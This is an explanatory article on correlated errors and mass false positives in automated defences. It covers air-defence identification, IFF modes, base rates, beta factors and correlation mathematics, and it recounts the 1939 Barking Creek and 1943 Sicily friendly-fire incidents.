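# Correlated misclassification and mass false positives in automated threat response

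## How automated defences decide what is a threat

An automated defence detects objects, classifies them as threats or non-threats, and acts on the result with little or no further human input. Air-defence batteries do this with aircraft and missiles, and antivirus programs do it with files. They classify objects by their features, such as an aircraft's speed or its reply to a radio challenge, or a sequence of bytes in a file. A *false positive* is a harmless or friendly object that the system classifies as a threat. In war, a false positive can lead to *fratricide*, or friendly fire, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

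If a defence classifies many objects by a single feature, and an adversary can imitate that feature or one fault can produce it, the defence may act against all of them within minutes. A *mass false positive* is a set of many false positives that arise together from one cause. Most recorded friendly-fire incidents involve one or a few aircraft, so concern about larger ones in air defence rests partly on inference from how the systems work.

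### From detection to firing

When a radar pulse returns an echo, the operator has only a detection. Under American air-defence doctrine as it stood in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a detection becomes a *track* only after a computer process or an operator has evaluated it. The track is the system's running record of one object, with its position, speed and assigned identity, and both people and computers then work from that record.

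A defence system's record of an object, called a track, can itself be incomplete or false. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, a chapter of a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, gives the example of an airborne radar that loses an aircraft behind a mountain. When the echo returns, the operator can no longer tell whether that aircraft took off from an enemy airfield. A system can also create a track when no object is there. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked for decades on the US Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system, describes a false ballistic-missile track that radar interference produced in Iraq in 2003.

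The next step is identification, which means working out whether the contact is friendly or hostile. Positive identification uses evidence about the contact itself, such as a correct reply to a radio challenge, a visual sighting or the airfield it came from. Procedural identification uses the contact's behaviour. An aircraft that keeps to the prescribed heights, routes and times counts as friendly, and one that strays may count as hostile if nothing else identifies it. A logic tree then classifies the contact as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown. Some systems, including Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis warships, can do this without an operator. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say automatic identification saves time and work in crowded skies, but warn that it can lead to attacks on friendly forces and civilians or accidentally protect an enemy.

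Operators can spread one error to many aircraft at this step through *formation assessment*, informally called guilt by association, in which they give the identity of one track to the other aircraft that appear to be flying with it. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, this usually works, but it would label a friendly fighter hostile if it were in hot pursuit of an enemy. Operators may also use a single track to represent a whole formation, in which case one wrong label applies to every aircraft in it. Gunners make a similar inference without being instructed to. In training exercises, an air-defence unit was much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile if it had just come under mock attack than if friendly aircraft had just flown over.

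*Threat classification* labels a track as harmless or as a kind of threat. In Patriot, a computer does this by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British summary of one of the 2003 shootdowns, says the lack of a reply to the radio challenge was one of those characteristics. Different rules apply to different threats. For example, a crew that sees an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on a radar's own signal) coming straight at it may be free to fire in self-defence without asking anyone.

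The last step is *engagement*, the decision to fire on a track and the firing itself. The Joint Chiefs separate the authority to prepare an attack from the authority to carry it out. A unit with only the authority to prepare may send a fighter to intercept the track or have a missile battery target it, but still needs permission to shoot. Commanders can delegate both powers, and often have little choice but to do so in a fast battle.

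The Office of Technology Assessment found that very few fratricides result purely from mechanical malfunction. Modern weapons nearly always go where people aim them, so the usual cause is that people aimed at the wrong target. The office took some encouragement from the number of steps before an attack, since correct information at any one of them can stop it, but different steps can rely on the same evidence. A missing radio reply, for example, can push a track towards "hostile" during identification and then count again during threat classification, so an operator who checks both results sees the same piece of evidence twice.

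### Automatic and semi-automatic mode

Patriot has two modes, which differ only in the firing decision. In *semi-automatic mode* the system fires only when a person approves, while in *automatic mode* it fires unless a person stops it. In both modes, according to Hawley, the radar detects and classifies the object while people add outside information and apply the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when to shoot. The operator can also abort the missile in flight in either mode.

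Because of that difference, a confused or slow crew prevents a shot in semi-automatic mode but allows it in automatic mode. If one cause produced a dozen false tracks, a semi-automatic system would fire at them all only if someone approved each shot, while an automatic system would do so unless someone noticed and stopped them. The crew might have no more time than the Patriot crew in the British case, which had about a minute to deal with one false track.

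People accept automatic mode because an engagement with a ballistic missile is too complex and too short for a person to direct each step, and a large salvo could overwhelm any crew. Hawley, otherwise a critic of how the Army used the mode, thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against these missiles. The trouble with Patriot's version is that its engineers adapted the logic from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s meant for nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where misidentification is far more likely. Hawley calls its automatic logic "brittle", meaning it copes badly with unusual or ambiguous situations, and objects that it leaves operators few points at which to influence an engagement short of stopping it.

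Automatic mode is most justified when many threats appear suddenly. A fault or deception that creates many false tracks would look the same to the crew, so it could lead them to use automatic mode when the threats are not real.

### Challenge and reply

*Identification friend or foe* (IFF) is a radio system in which a defender's interrogator sends a challenge and a transponder on the aircraft answers automatically. The system treats a correct coded reply as proof that the aircraft is friendly. The interrogator's antenna points in the same direction as the radar, so the operator can tell which radar echo the reply belongs to.

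The earliest versions did not rely on a secret. In 1937 the British fitted a few aircraft with a wire and a switch that made the radar echo grow and shrink in a regular pattern. This worked for single aircraft, but in a group the patterns would have been jumbled. Two years later the US Navy got much the same effect from a set of rotating rods on top of a destroyer, a device so simple that an enemy could easily have copied it.

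Later systems send the transponder different queries, called *modes*, by changing the gap between two radio pulses. Modes 1, 2 and 3 are unencrypted, so an enemy can send the same queries to trick friendly aircraft into revealing where they are, or learn the replies and use them to appear friendly. Mode 3 is the same as the civilian Mode A, whose 4,096 possible replies let air traffic controllers tell one airliner from another.

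Mode 4 dealt with this by encrypting the challenge. Work on an encrypted mode began in 1954, and RTX, a manufacturer of IFF equipment, dates military reliance on Mode 4 to the 1960s. A Mode 4 transponder does not reply to a challenge that fails its check. An enemy who cannot read a valid signal may still be able to record it and send it again, so the keys have to change often. Aviation Today (2019) reported that Mode 4 keys changed once a day, and the 1993 study describes a cumbersome routine in which crews set printed keys into the equipment mechanically. FlightGlobal lists further complaints: short range, replies that garbled one another and doubts about the encryption itself.

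The US National Security Agency, the Joint Chiefs and NATO set 30 June 2020 as the date for Mode 5 to replace Mode 4. Mode 5 encrypts both challenge and reply, and delays each reply by a random interval so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. It also adds a "lethal interrogation", a final challenge just before firing, which is meant to prevent fratricide by getting a reply even from a transponder on standby. In joint trials off the US East Coast in June 2013, Patriot and Aegis both fell short in using lethal interrogation, according to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E. Aegis could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Until the Navy corrected the manual, any ship's crew that followed those instructions would presumably have had the same problem.

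A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is harder to interpret. It may mean an enemy, a neutral aircraft, a broken transponder, jamming, or a code that somebody failed to load. The Ministry of Defence found two of these problems in the 2003 case: the Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had no Mode 1 codes.

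Some causes of silence affect many aircraft at once. A battery that lacks the codes for a mode cannot use that mode to identify any aircraft. Pilots can also choose to go silent as a group. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that in Vietnam they switched off their IFF as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared that a challenge would trigger the transponder and give them away. If pilots in a formation forget to switch it back on when they return, defenders on their own side see a group of unidentified aircraft.

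### Features an adversary can fake

A *spoofable feature* is a property used in classification that an adversary can imitate, suppress or plant. The 1993 study uses "spoofing" only for an enemy who passes as a friend. The wider sense is useful because different kinds of fakery cause different errors. Imitating a friendly sign gets an enemy through the defence, while suppressing friendly signs or planting hostile ones can make the defence fire at the wrong objects.

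| Feature | Can an adversary imitate it? | Suppress it? | Plant it where it does not belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, descent, heading | Yes, within what the vehicle can fly | Partly, by flying differently | Yes, as a false track |
| Radar return | Partly | Partly | Yes, with a decoy or reflector |
| Radio and radar emissions | Yes, in principle | Yes, by staying silent | Yes, with a transmitter elsewhere |
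| Position in a safe corridor | Yes, after finding the corridor | Yes, by upsetting a friend's navigation | Yes, as a false track |
| IFF reply | Easier without encryption, hard with it | Yes, by jamming | As hard as imitating it |

Speed, descent and heading are the weakest basis for a decision, because friendly aircraft can match the pattern of a threat even when no one is trying to deceive the system. The Tornado matched it by starting its descent towards its home airfield.

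A radar return carries more detail. The spinning blades of a jet engine, for example, shift the frequency of the echo in a pattern characteristic of that engine. But this identifies only the engine, and the Boeing 757 airliner shares an engine with the C-17 military transport. An enemy who knew which details the software compared could also try to hide or alter them. The 1993 study concluded that the methods would have to stay secret even from some allies.

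Emissions are similarly limited. They can reveal what kind of equipment an aircraft carries, because each type of radio or radar has its own frequencies and pulse patterns, but they do not always reveal whose side the aircraft is on. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and France flew some of the same types of French-made aircraft.

Missile crews guard strips of airspace that friendly aircraft may enter only through marked corridors, and can treat anything else in the strip as hostile. An enemy who watches friendly traffic will soon work out where the corridors are, so commanders have to move them frequently. After any move, a squadron that missed the update will fly the old corridor together, and all its aircraft can be mistaken for hostile at once.

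Combining several features helps to the extent that they fail independently. The Office of Technology Assessment favoured pairing IFF with methods that need no cooperation from the target, but admitted in a footnote that the two might not be independent, since battle damage could change an aircraft's radar signature and disable its IFF transponder at the same time.

### Why defenders accept false positives

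A *false negative* is the opposite mistake, a real threat that the system classifies as harmless. With the same sensors and the same time to decide, a defence can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, criteria loose enough to identify every missile will also classify some aircraft as missiles.

How readily defenders should treat an unidentified aircraft as hostile depends on how much damage a missed attacker could do. An aircraft carrier is a very valuable target with thousands of people aboard, and a single attacker that gets through can disable it. The US Navy's wartime rule, as the Office of Technology Assessment describes it, was to assume that any aircraft approaching the carrier was hostile unless it showed that it was friendly or at least no threat. Fighter pilots defending a wide area made the opposite assumption, because another layer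 of defence stood behind them and no single target mattered as much. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder was therefore at greater risk of being shot down near a carrier.

If commanders consider losing the ship a hundred times worse than losing one friendly aircraft, and assume that any attacker they let pass will sink it, they should fire on any track with more than about a one in a hundred chance of being hostile. Most of the tracks they fire on could then be friendly, even if everyone followed the rule. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept a version of this reasoning. When many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, possibly with weapons of mass destruction, they say it may be necessary to rely on weaker identification and accept a greater risk of friendly fire so that no "leaker" reaches its target.

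Accepting some friendly fire is harder to justify when few of the aircraft in the sky are hostile. In test-range exercises before 1993, a few percent of the targets identified as hostile were friendly. The Office of Technology Assessment thought NATO might have tolerated that error rate in a struggle for survival against the Warsaw Pact. But a force that owns most of the aircraft in the air could lose as many to its own side as to the enemy.

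Commanders in the 1991 Gulf War chose to accept false negatives instead, by keeping Patriot on permanent hold against aircraft. Ground-based defences shot down none of the friendly aircraft that strayed into the Army's defended zones, which happened many times, but Patriot also played essentially no part in defending against aircraft.

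## Why shared errors are worse than independent ones

An accurate detector can still raise mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose an air-defence system examines 10,000 tracks in a month and 10 of them are enemy missiles. The *base rate*, the share of examined objects that are real threats, is one in a thousand. The system recognises 99% of the missiles and misclassifies 1% of the harmless tracks, so it raises about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Each alarm has only a 9% chance of being real.

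Bayes' rule gives the general result, with the vertical bar standing for "given":

P(threat | alarm) = P(threat) × P(alarm | threat) ÷ [P(threat) × P(alarm | threat) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

The numerator is the share of all tracks that are threats and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also set one off. In the example, this comes to 0.00099 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.00999), or about 9%. Many people would guess 99% because they look at the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the missiles are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy.

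Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to software that watches computers for break-ins. He imagined a small site that logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from attacks. If a program caught every attack record and misclassified one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it misclassified one in 1,000, only 2% would be. The detection rate mattered much less. A program that caught only 70% of attack records would still have 58% real alarms if it misclassified one harmless record in 100,000.

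The base rate also changes with circumstances. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were missiles, the same air-defence system would raise 990 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 92% of its alarms would be real. A system that performs well in a simulated mass raid may therefore do badly on a quiet front, which is roughly the situation Patriot crews faced in Iraq in 2003. Commanders who fire on anything with more than a one in a hundred chance of being hostile would fire on all of the roughly 110 tracks that set off alarms in the quiet month.

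Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are false, but not their timing. A hundred false alarms in a month might come three or four a day, or all in the same minute.

### The same average with a different worst case

Suppose a defence faces N harmless targets, such as friendly aircraft, and has probability p of misclassifying each one as a threat. The expected number of false positives is Np whether or not the errors are linked, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

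The *variance*, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that average, does depend on the links. Let r be the correlation between the errors on any two targets. It is 0 if the errors are independent, and 1 if the defence always misclassifies both targets or neither. The probability that it misclassifies both is p² + rp(1 − p), a relation that *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) uses for borrowers who may default together. When r is above 0 the errors are *correlated*: they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. The variance of the number of false positives is then:

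variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each target contributes p(1 − p), which gives the part outside the bracket. Each target also adds rp(1 − p) for every one of the N − 1 others it is paired with. *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables* (2014) derives the same formula in a standardised form. With 100 targets there are 100 individual terms but 9,900 pairings, so even a weak correlation has a large effect. An r of 0.01 roughly doubles the variance, and an r of 0.1 multiplies it by almost 11.

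Suppose N is 100 and p is 0.01, so that the defence makes one false positive on average each time it examines the group. If the errors are independent, it makes none about 37% of the time and rarely more than three or four. The chance of ten or more is about one in 13 million, so a defence that examined such a group every day would make that many errors about once in 36,000 years.

Suppose instead that the defence makes errors only when a common fault occurs. The fault has a probability of 0.01 and causes the defence to misclassify all 100 targets. Each target still has a 1% chance of being misclassified, and the average number of false positives is still one. But r is now 1, the variance has risen from 0.99 to 99, and the chance of ten or more false positives is one in a hundred. With one group a day, the defence would misclassify an entire group about every three months.

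A short test would make a defence with a common fault look better than one with independent errors, even though it is more dangerous. Over ten trials, the defence with the common fault would have a 90% chance of making no mistakes, while the other would probably make about ten.

Both defences misclassify the same number of aircraft in the long run, but the second is worse because harm is not simply proportional to the number lost. A force that could replace one aircraft a day may be unable to fight after losing a hundred in one morning. If harm grew with the square of the number lost, for example, the expected harm would be about fifty times greater with the common fault. Commanders can also stop firing after an isolated mistake and look for the cause before the next one, whereas a hundred simultaneous mistakes leave no time for that. One advantage of shared errors is that a single repair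 can remove all of them, but defenders only benefit if they find the fault before it does its damage or survive the first occurrence.

### A common trigger

Most real faults would not be so absolute. A *common trigger* is one event, signal or fault that raises the chance of error for many targets at once. Let q be the probability that it occurs. When it does, the defence misclassifies each target with probability a, and otherwise with a lower probability b. The overall error rate for each target is:

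p = qa + (1 − q)b

Assume that the trigger is the only link between the errors, so that once it has or hasn't occurred, the targets are independent. The defence then misclassifies two given targets together with probability qa² + (1 − q)b². Setting this equal to p² + rp(1 − p) and solving for r gives:

r = q(1 − q)(a − b)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

The correlation r depends on the gap between a and b. If the trigger makes no difference to the error rate, the gap is zero and so is r. If a is 1 and b is 0, then p equals q and r is 1, as in the common-fault example.

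The table compares five defences that each examine 100 harmless targets and make about one false positive on average.

| Type of error | q | a | b | r | Chance of 10 or more | Chance of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | none | – | 0.01 | 0 | 0.000008% | practically nil |
| Trigger affects every target | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Trigger affects about half | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1% | 0.5% |
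| Frequent, mild trigger | 0.092 | 0.109 | 0 | 0.1 | 6% | practically nil |
| Rare trigger that affects every target | 0.001 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A trigger that affects only half the targets lowers r to 0.25 but leaves the chance of ten or more errors at one in a hundred. The last two rows have the same average and correlation but very different risks. The mild trigger causes about eleven errors on one occasion in eleven, while the rare one causes a hundred errors on one occasion in a thousand. A measured correlation therefore indicates that errors may cluster, but it does not give the size of the largest cluster. To determine that size, an engineer needs to know what the trigger is and what happens when it occurs.

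### When an adversary controls the trigger

If the trigger is an accident, such as a component wearing out, q is a frequency that engineers can estimate from past operation. But if an adversary can produce the trigger, q depends on when the adversary chooses to do so.

Suppose a trigger occurs by accident in one of every 10,000 groups of 100 harmless targets. The defence misclassifies 90% of targets when the trigger is present (a = 0.9) and 0.1% when it is absent (b = 0.001). Its overall error rate is about 0.0011, or roughly one false positive for every nine groups. After 1,000 groups there is still a 90% chance that the trigger has never occurred, so the defence's record, though accurate, almost entirely reflects b. An adversary who has discovered the trigger can then make it present during an attack (q = 1), and the defence will misclassify about 90 of the next 100 harmless targets.

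The formula for r gives zero when q is 1 because correlation measures how errors vary together from one occasion to another, and a trigger that is certain adds no such variation. All the targets have an error rate of 0.9. The danger appears as a higher average error rate, so a defender who monitored only the correlation would miss it.

An adversary can also choose to act when N is largest, for instance when a big formation is returning to base, whereas random faults occur regardless of N. Axelsson expected attacks on intrusion detectors themselves to increase as more organisations installed them. He also repeated old advice for burglars that exploits the base rate, which is to break in during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

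Not every trigger is easy to exploit. The adversary has to find the trigger and be able to produce it, and may get to use it only once before the defender repairs the fault. Defenders can also measure a directly by producing the trigger themselves in a test, but this works only for triggers they have thought of, and years of normal operation will not reveal the others.

### Four sources of correlation

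The trigger model applies to many kinds of fault, but the remedy depends on what links the errors. Four sources of correlation account for most of the cases in later sections, and an incident can involve more than one.

With a *shared signal*, many targets show the same misleading feature. For example, a squadron may forget to switch its IFF transponders back on, or a group of decoys may all return the same radar echo. The equipment may be working as designed. A second radar of the same type won't help, because it will receive the same echo, but checking an unrelated feature might.

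*Shared decision logic* means that one rule or model classifies many targets, or that many units use copies of it. One badly chosen speed threshold in the software can lead every battery to mistake the same kind of friendly aircraft for a missile, and buying more batteries with that software only increases the number that will make the mistake.

Machine-learning models can share logic even when they are not copies of one another. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, consider several models that are each accurate overall. If each model learns from its own independent data and has a probability e of misclassifying a particular object, then k models all misclassify it with probability e to the power k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. If they all learn from one dataset, they may share its gaps. Suppose one aircraft in a thousand is of a rare friendly type,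 and engineers train every model on the same 1,000 randomly drawn examples. There is a 37% chance that the examples include none of that type, in which case every model may fail to recognise it, however many models there are. With 5,000 examples, the chance falls below 1%.

Cohen and colleagues also distinguish errors that come from the data from errors that come from random choices during training. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can help with the second kind, but it cannot add examples missing from the data.

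A *shared outage* removes evidence that would have shown many targets to be harmless. A battery might lose its data link to headquarters, or start the day without the current IFF codes. Friendly aircraft then send correct replies that the battery cannot read. This causes false positives if the system fires without the evidence. If it holds fire, it misses real threats instead.

Finally, an error can pass from one unit to the next. One battery labels a track hostile and sends the label to its neighbours, or one gun crew opens fire and others take the firing as proof of an attack. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a set of lecture notes on data-centre reliability, includes a human version, "following a mistaken leader", among the ways that several components or people can fail together.

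Errors that spread from unit to unit don't need an outside trigger that affects everyone at once. In the simplest model, each mistaken unit leads m others, on average, to make the same mistake. If m is below 1, one initial error grows to an average of 1 ÷ (1 − m) errors in total, which is five if m is 0.8 and ten if m is 0.9. If m is above 1, the error can spread until it reaches every unit or somebody stops it. A small increase in how readily crews copy one another can therefore turn a local mistake into a general one. But because these errors occur one after another, there may be time to interrupt them, unlike when every unit misreads the same signal in the same second.

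The four also differ in how easily engineers can foresee them. *Common Cause Failures* rates the loss of a supporting system, such as electrical power, as easy to anticipate and easy to guard against if designers plan for it. It gives a design flaw common to all components its lowest rating on both counts. By that standard, a flaw in shared decision logic should be harder to foresee than a shared outage.

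### Why two sensors that agree may add little

An obvious protection is to require two sensors to agree before the system fires. In the quiet month described earlier, one track in a thousand was a missile, and a single alarm had a 9% chance of being real. If a second sensor is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both will misclassify only one harmless track in 10,000. When both raise an alarm, the chance that the threat is real rises to 91%.

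That improvement depends on the errors being independent. Reliability engineers have long had the same problem with backup equipment. A plant may have two pumps so that one can take over from the other, but a flood will stop both. They describe this with the *beta factor*, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables its backups. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then both fail with probability:

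βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers independent failures that happen to coincide. When Q is small, the first term dominates even if β is modest. *Common Cause Failures* gives the example of ten components that each have a 0.01 chance of failing (Q = 0.01). If they fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰. If 1% of each component's failures come from a shared cause (β = 0.01), the chance is about 10⁻⁴, which is 10¹⁶ times higher. Adding an eleventh component would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would disable it too.

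The same calculation works for sensors if a false positive counts as a "failure". In the quiet month, Q is 0.01. The table below assumes that the sensors detect real missiles independently of each other.

| Share of false positives with a common cause (β) | Both sensors misclassify a harmless track | Chance that a threat is real when both raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 0.1 | about 1 in 900 | 48% |
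| 0.5 | about 1 in 200 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

When the beta factor (β) is 0.1, the two sensors agree on a false alarm about as often as on a real missile, and when it is 1, the added sensor has almost no value. An adversary who can produce the common cause at will can effectively raise β to 1 when it is useful to do so, whatever its value was in peacetime.

Even industries that keep careful records find it hard to estimate how often failures have a common cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, used a related measure for American nuclear plants and found that the shared fraction was two to three times the general estimate when the cause was environmental, such as debris or extreme temperature. Recorded common-cause events also fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, which leaves analysts with less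 data. Mass false positives in air defence are rarer still, so any beta factor for them would be largely a guess. For digital controls that can disable several machines at once, Ma and colleagues recommend tracing the dependencies instead of relying on a general factor, and this seems the better approach for automated defences too.

Adding sensors has limited benefit when their errors are correlated. If k sensors have errors with correlation r, they are worth about k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r] independent ones. At r = 0.1, nine sensors are worth five independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above ten. The correlation can be higher for AI models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine language models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their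 errors.

A large number of alarms can mislead a crew in the same way as a large number of sensors. Suppose 100 tracks turn hostile at once. If false positives were independent, with a probability of 0.01 each, the chance that all 100 were false would be 10⁻²⁰⁰, and the crew could be sure that a raid had begun. But suppose a real raid of that size happens on one day in 10,000, and a fault that makes 100 harmless tracks look hostile happens on one day in 1,000. The chance that the raid is real is then 9%, the same as for a single alarm in the quiet month. Another hundred alarms would not change that if the fault could produce them too. The crew would need evidence that the fault could not affect, such as a report from someone who can see the sky.

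## Errors that spread between shooters in 1939 and 1943

One error can affect many targets even when people, rather than computers, decide what to shoot at. British fighter pilots in 1939 and Allied gunners in 1943 both fired on their own side after a mistake spread from one group to the next. Of the four sources of correlation, the main one in both cases was an error passing between units, although a radar fault also played a large part in 1939.

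### Barking Creek, 6 September 1939

Britain had been at war for three days. The RAF's Fighter Command relied on a network of radar stations, observer posts and gun batteries that reported by telephone to its headquarters, which sent up fighters. At about 6:15 a.m., a searchlight battery on Mersea Island, off the Essex coast, reported hearing an unidentified aircraft overhead. Fog had cut visibility on the ground to about ten feet, so the crew could not see the aircraft. The regional headquarters ordered fighters from North Weald, an airfield north-east of London, to investigate.

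*The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) uses squadron records to reconstruct what followed. Twelve Hurricane fighters of 151 Squadron took off at 6:30. The radar station at Canewdon, near Southend, then plotted them as enemy aircraft approaching from the east.

Canewdon belonged to Chain Home, a line of early-warning stations along the coast. According to the RAF Museum's *RADAR*, the stations' fixed aerials "floodlit" a vast area with radio pulses. Echoes could also come from behind a station, over land, and an electronic block was supposed to remove them. At Canewdon the block had failed, so a fighter to the west of the station appeared on the screen at the same distance to the east, over the sea. As the fighter flew towards the coast and neared the station, its false plot moved closer too, as a raider would.

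Headquarters responded to the new plots by sending up more fighters, which produced more plots and so more apparent evidence of a raid. Fourteen Hurricanes of 56 Squadron took off ten minutes after the first squadron, and twelve Spitfires of 74 Squadron five minutes after that. In all, 116 aircraft went up and crews readied another 24. If each group of fighters looks like a raid, and headquarters sends up more than one new group to meet it, the apparent raid grows until the airfields run out of aircraft or somebody in the air recognises the mistake.

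Two of 56 Squadron's Hurricanes, flown by Frank Rose and Montagu Hulton-Harrop, were some distance from the others. Pilots of 74 Squadron, who expected to meet Germans, mistook the pair for Messerschmitts escorting a larger formation. Their flight leader, Adolph Malan, ordered an attack, and Vincent Byrne and John Freeborn opened fire. Freeborn's shots killed Hulton-Harrop, the first RAF fighter pilot to die in the war. Rose crash-landed in a field. On the way home, Freeborn tried to attack what he believed was a German bomber, until a fellow pilot flew in front of him.

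Many accounts begin with the radar fault, but Black puts the searchlight battery's report first and says the fault mattered only once the Hurricanes were airborne. If Black is right, a working radar would not have prevented the first launch, though it might have prevented most of the later ones. Nobody has settled what the battery heard. Some pilots were told it was one of the RAF's own aircraft, while Hugh Dowding, who had led Fighter Command, said in 1954 that it was a Dutch civilian plane.

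Popular accounts also put much of the blame on individuals. They usually say that headquarters asked for six fighters, the commander at North Weald sent fourteen, and Rose and Hulton-Harrop took off without permission. But the squadron records list twelve other Hurricanes as already in the air by then, and Rose wrote in a statement released in 2014 that his commander had ordered him to his aircraft.

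Malan later said he had cancelled his order to attack, but none of the other pilots heard him. Black suggests that a device called pipsqueak may have interrupted him. It took over a fighter's radio for fourteen seconds in every minute to transmit a signal that ground stations used to locate the aircraft. This is possible, but a short message sent at a random moment would overlap with those fourteen seconds only about a quarter of the time, and Malan's aircraft may not have carried the device. A court martial acquitted Byrne and Freeborn.

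The radar and the headquarters staff misidentified a large part of Fighter Command's own force as a raid, yet pilots shot down only two aircraft. Each pilot still had to find a target and look at it, and the morning was clear above the fog. The radar fault affected what the pilots expected to see, but not what a Hurricane looked like. Engineers found the fault a week later.

### Sicily, 11 July 1943

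American and British troops landed on the south coast of Sicily on 10 July 1943. The next morning General George Patton, who commanded the American ground forces, ordered about 2,000 paratroopers of the 504th Regimental Combat Team to fly in from Tunisia that night and jump over an airfield near Gela that his troops already held.

Matthew Ridgway, the paratroopers' divisional commander, had worried for weeks that the invasion fleet would fire on them. *Airborne Reinforcement*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of the campaign, records that the navy refused him a safe corridor in June. On 7 July the navy agreed to hold its fire if the planes kept to a set route and flew the last leg over land. Planners therefore laid out a two-mile-wide corridor that ran entirely over friendly lines, and the pilots were to fly it at 1,000 feet.

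Patton radioed a warning to his commanders at 8:45 am, but it travelled slowly. Decoding took time, the landings had damaged many radios, and the ships were busy fighting off air attacks. Joseph Connor writes on HistoryNet that Vice Admiral Kent Hewitt, who commanded the American ships, learned only at 5:47 pm that the drop would take place that night. Ridgway visited six anti-aircraft crews during the afternoon and found that one had heard nothing. The warning may also have given the wrong time. It told units to expect the planes between 11 pm and 12:30 am, but by Connor's account the first reached the coast at about 10:30 pm.

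German and Italian aircraft attacked throughout the day. In mid-afternoon about thirty German bombers hit an ammunition ship, the *Robert Rowan*, which exploded, leaving a column of smoke that guided later raids. At 8 pm Patton tried to cancel the drop because he thought the gunners were too jumpy, but the transports had already left and were out of radio contact. A massive raid began at about 9:50. The bombers withdrew just before the transports crossed the coast, and the gunfire died down.

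The first paratroopers jumped over the airfield at 10:40 without drawing fire. The second flight was in sight of its last checkpoint when a single machine gun opened fire. Within minutes guns were firing along the whole beachhead and from the ships offshore. Investigators never determined whether the first gunner was on land or at sea.

Each group of planes seems to have met heavier fire than the one before, and the last group suffered the greatest losses. The planes flashed amber recognition lights under their bellies, but most gunners did not see them or did not know what they meant. Eight pilots turned back to Tunisia with their paratroopers still aboard. The destroyer *Beatty* fired for five seconds at a plane that had come down in the sea before the ship's crew realised it was American. Soldiers shot at paratroopers who had landed, and shouting the password did not help because the ground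 troops had a different one.

A few people stopped the firing locally. Colonel Reuben Tucker, who commanded the 504th, landed near five tanks and made their crews cease fire, and a chaplain crawled behind a soldier who was shooting at the chaplain's group and tapped him on the shoulder. Neither *Airborne Reinforcement* nor Connor describes a general order that stopped the firing, and elsewhere the guns kept firing while planes were within reach. Some pilots reported fire for as much as thirty miles after leaving Sicily.

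### How many aircraft were lost

*Airborne Reinforcement* reports that 23 of the 144 aircraft (16%) never returned and another 37 came back badly damaged. The 504th had 81 dead, 132 wounded and 16 missing. Connor adds 7 dead, 30 wounded and 53 missing among the aircrews, for a total of 319 casualties.

Other official figures don't quite match. *Conquest of Sicily*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, also gives 23 aircraft lost, but says that over half of those that returned were badly damaged, which would mean at least 61 damaged aircraft. A page on the U.S. Army website gives 33 transports shot down and over 300 paratroopers lost. The 33 may be an error for 23, and the figure of over 300 is close to the combined casualties of paratroopers and aircrews.

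Allied guns may not have shot down all 23 planes. Enemy machine guns near Comiso brought down at least one. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that friendly fire destroyed perhaps 25 transports in all the airborne missions over Sicily, including 11 during a British drop on 13 July. That would leave at most about 14 for the night of 11 July. Even this lower figure is several times the three jets lost over Kuwait in 2026.

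The drop on 13 July also makes it harder to dismiss the first disaster as a fluke. Planners again arranged the mission late, and ships again lay in the planes' path. Allied guns destroyed 11 of the 124 Allied aircraft and damaged another 50.

### Copying or a shared mistake

Arthur Tedder, the Allied air commander, thought that gunners had copied one another. "AA [anti-aircraft] firing at night is infectious and control almost impossible," he wrote. Admiral Andrew Cunningham, the naval commander, gave an explanation that doesn't depend on copying. He said that at night all ships fire at once on any aircraft that approaches, especially a low one, because they would otherwise suffer severe losses. If he was right, each crew could have made the same mistake independently, because they had all just been through the same raid and saw the same low-flying planes.

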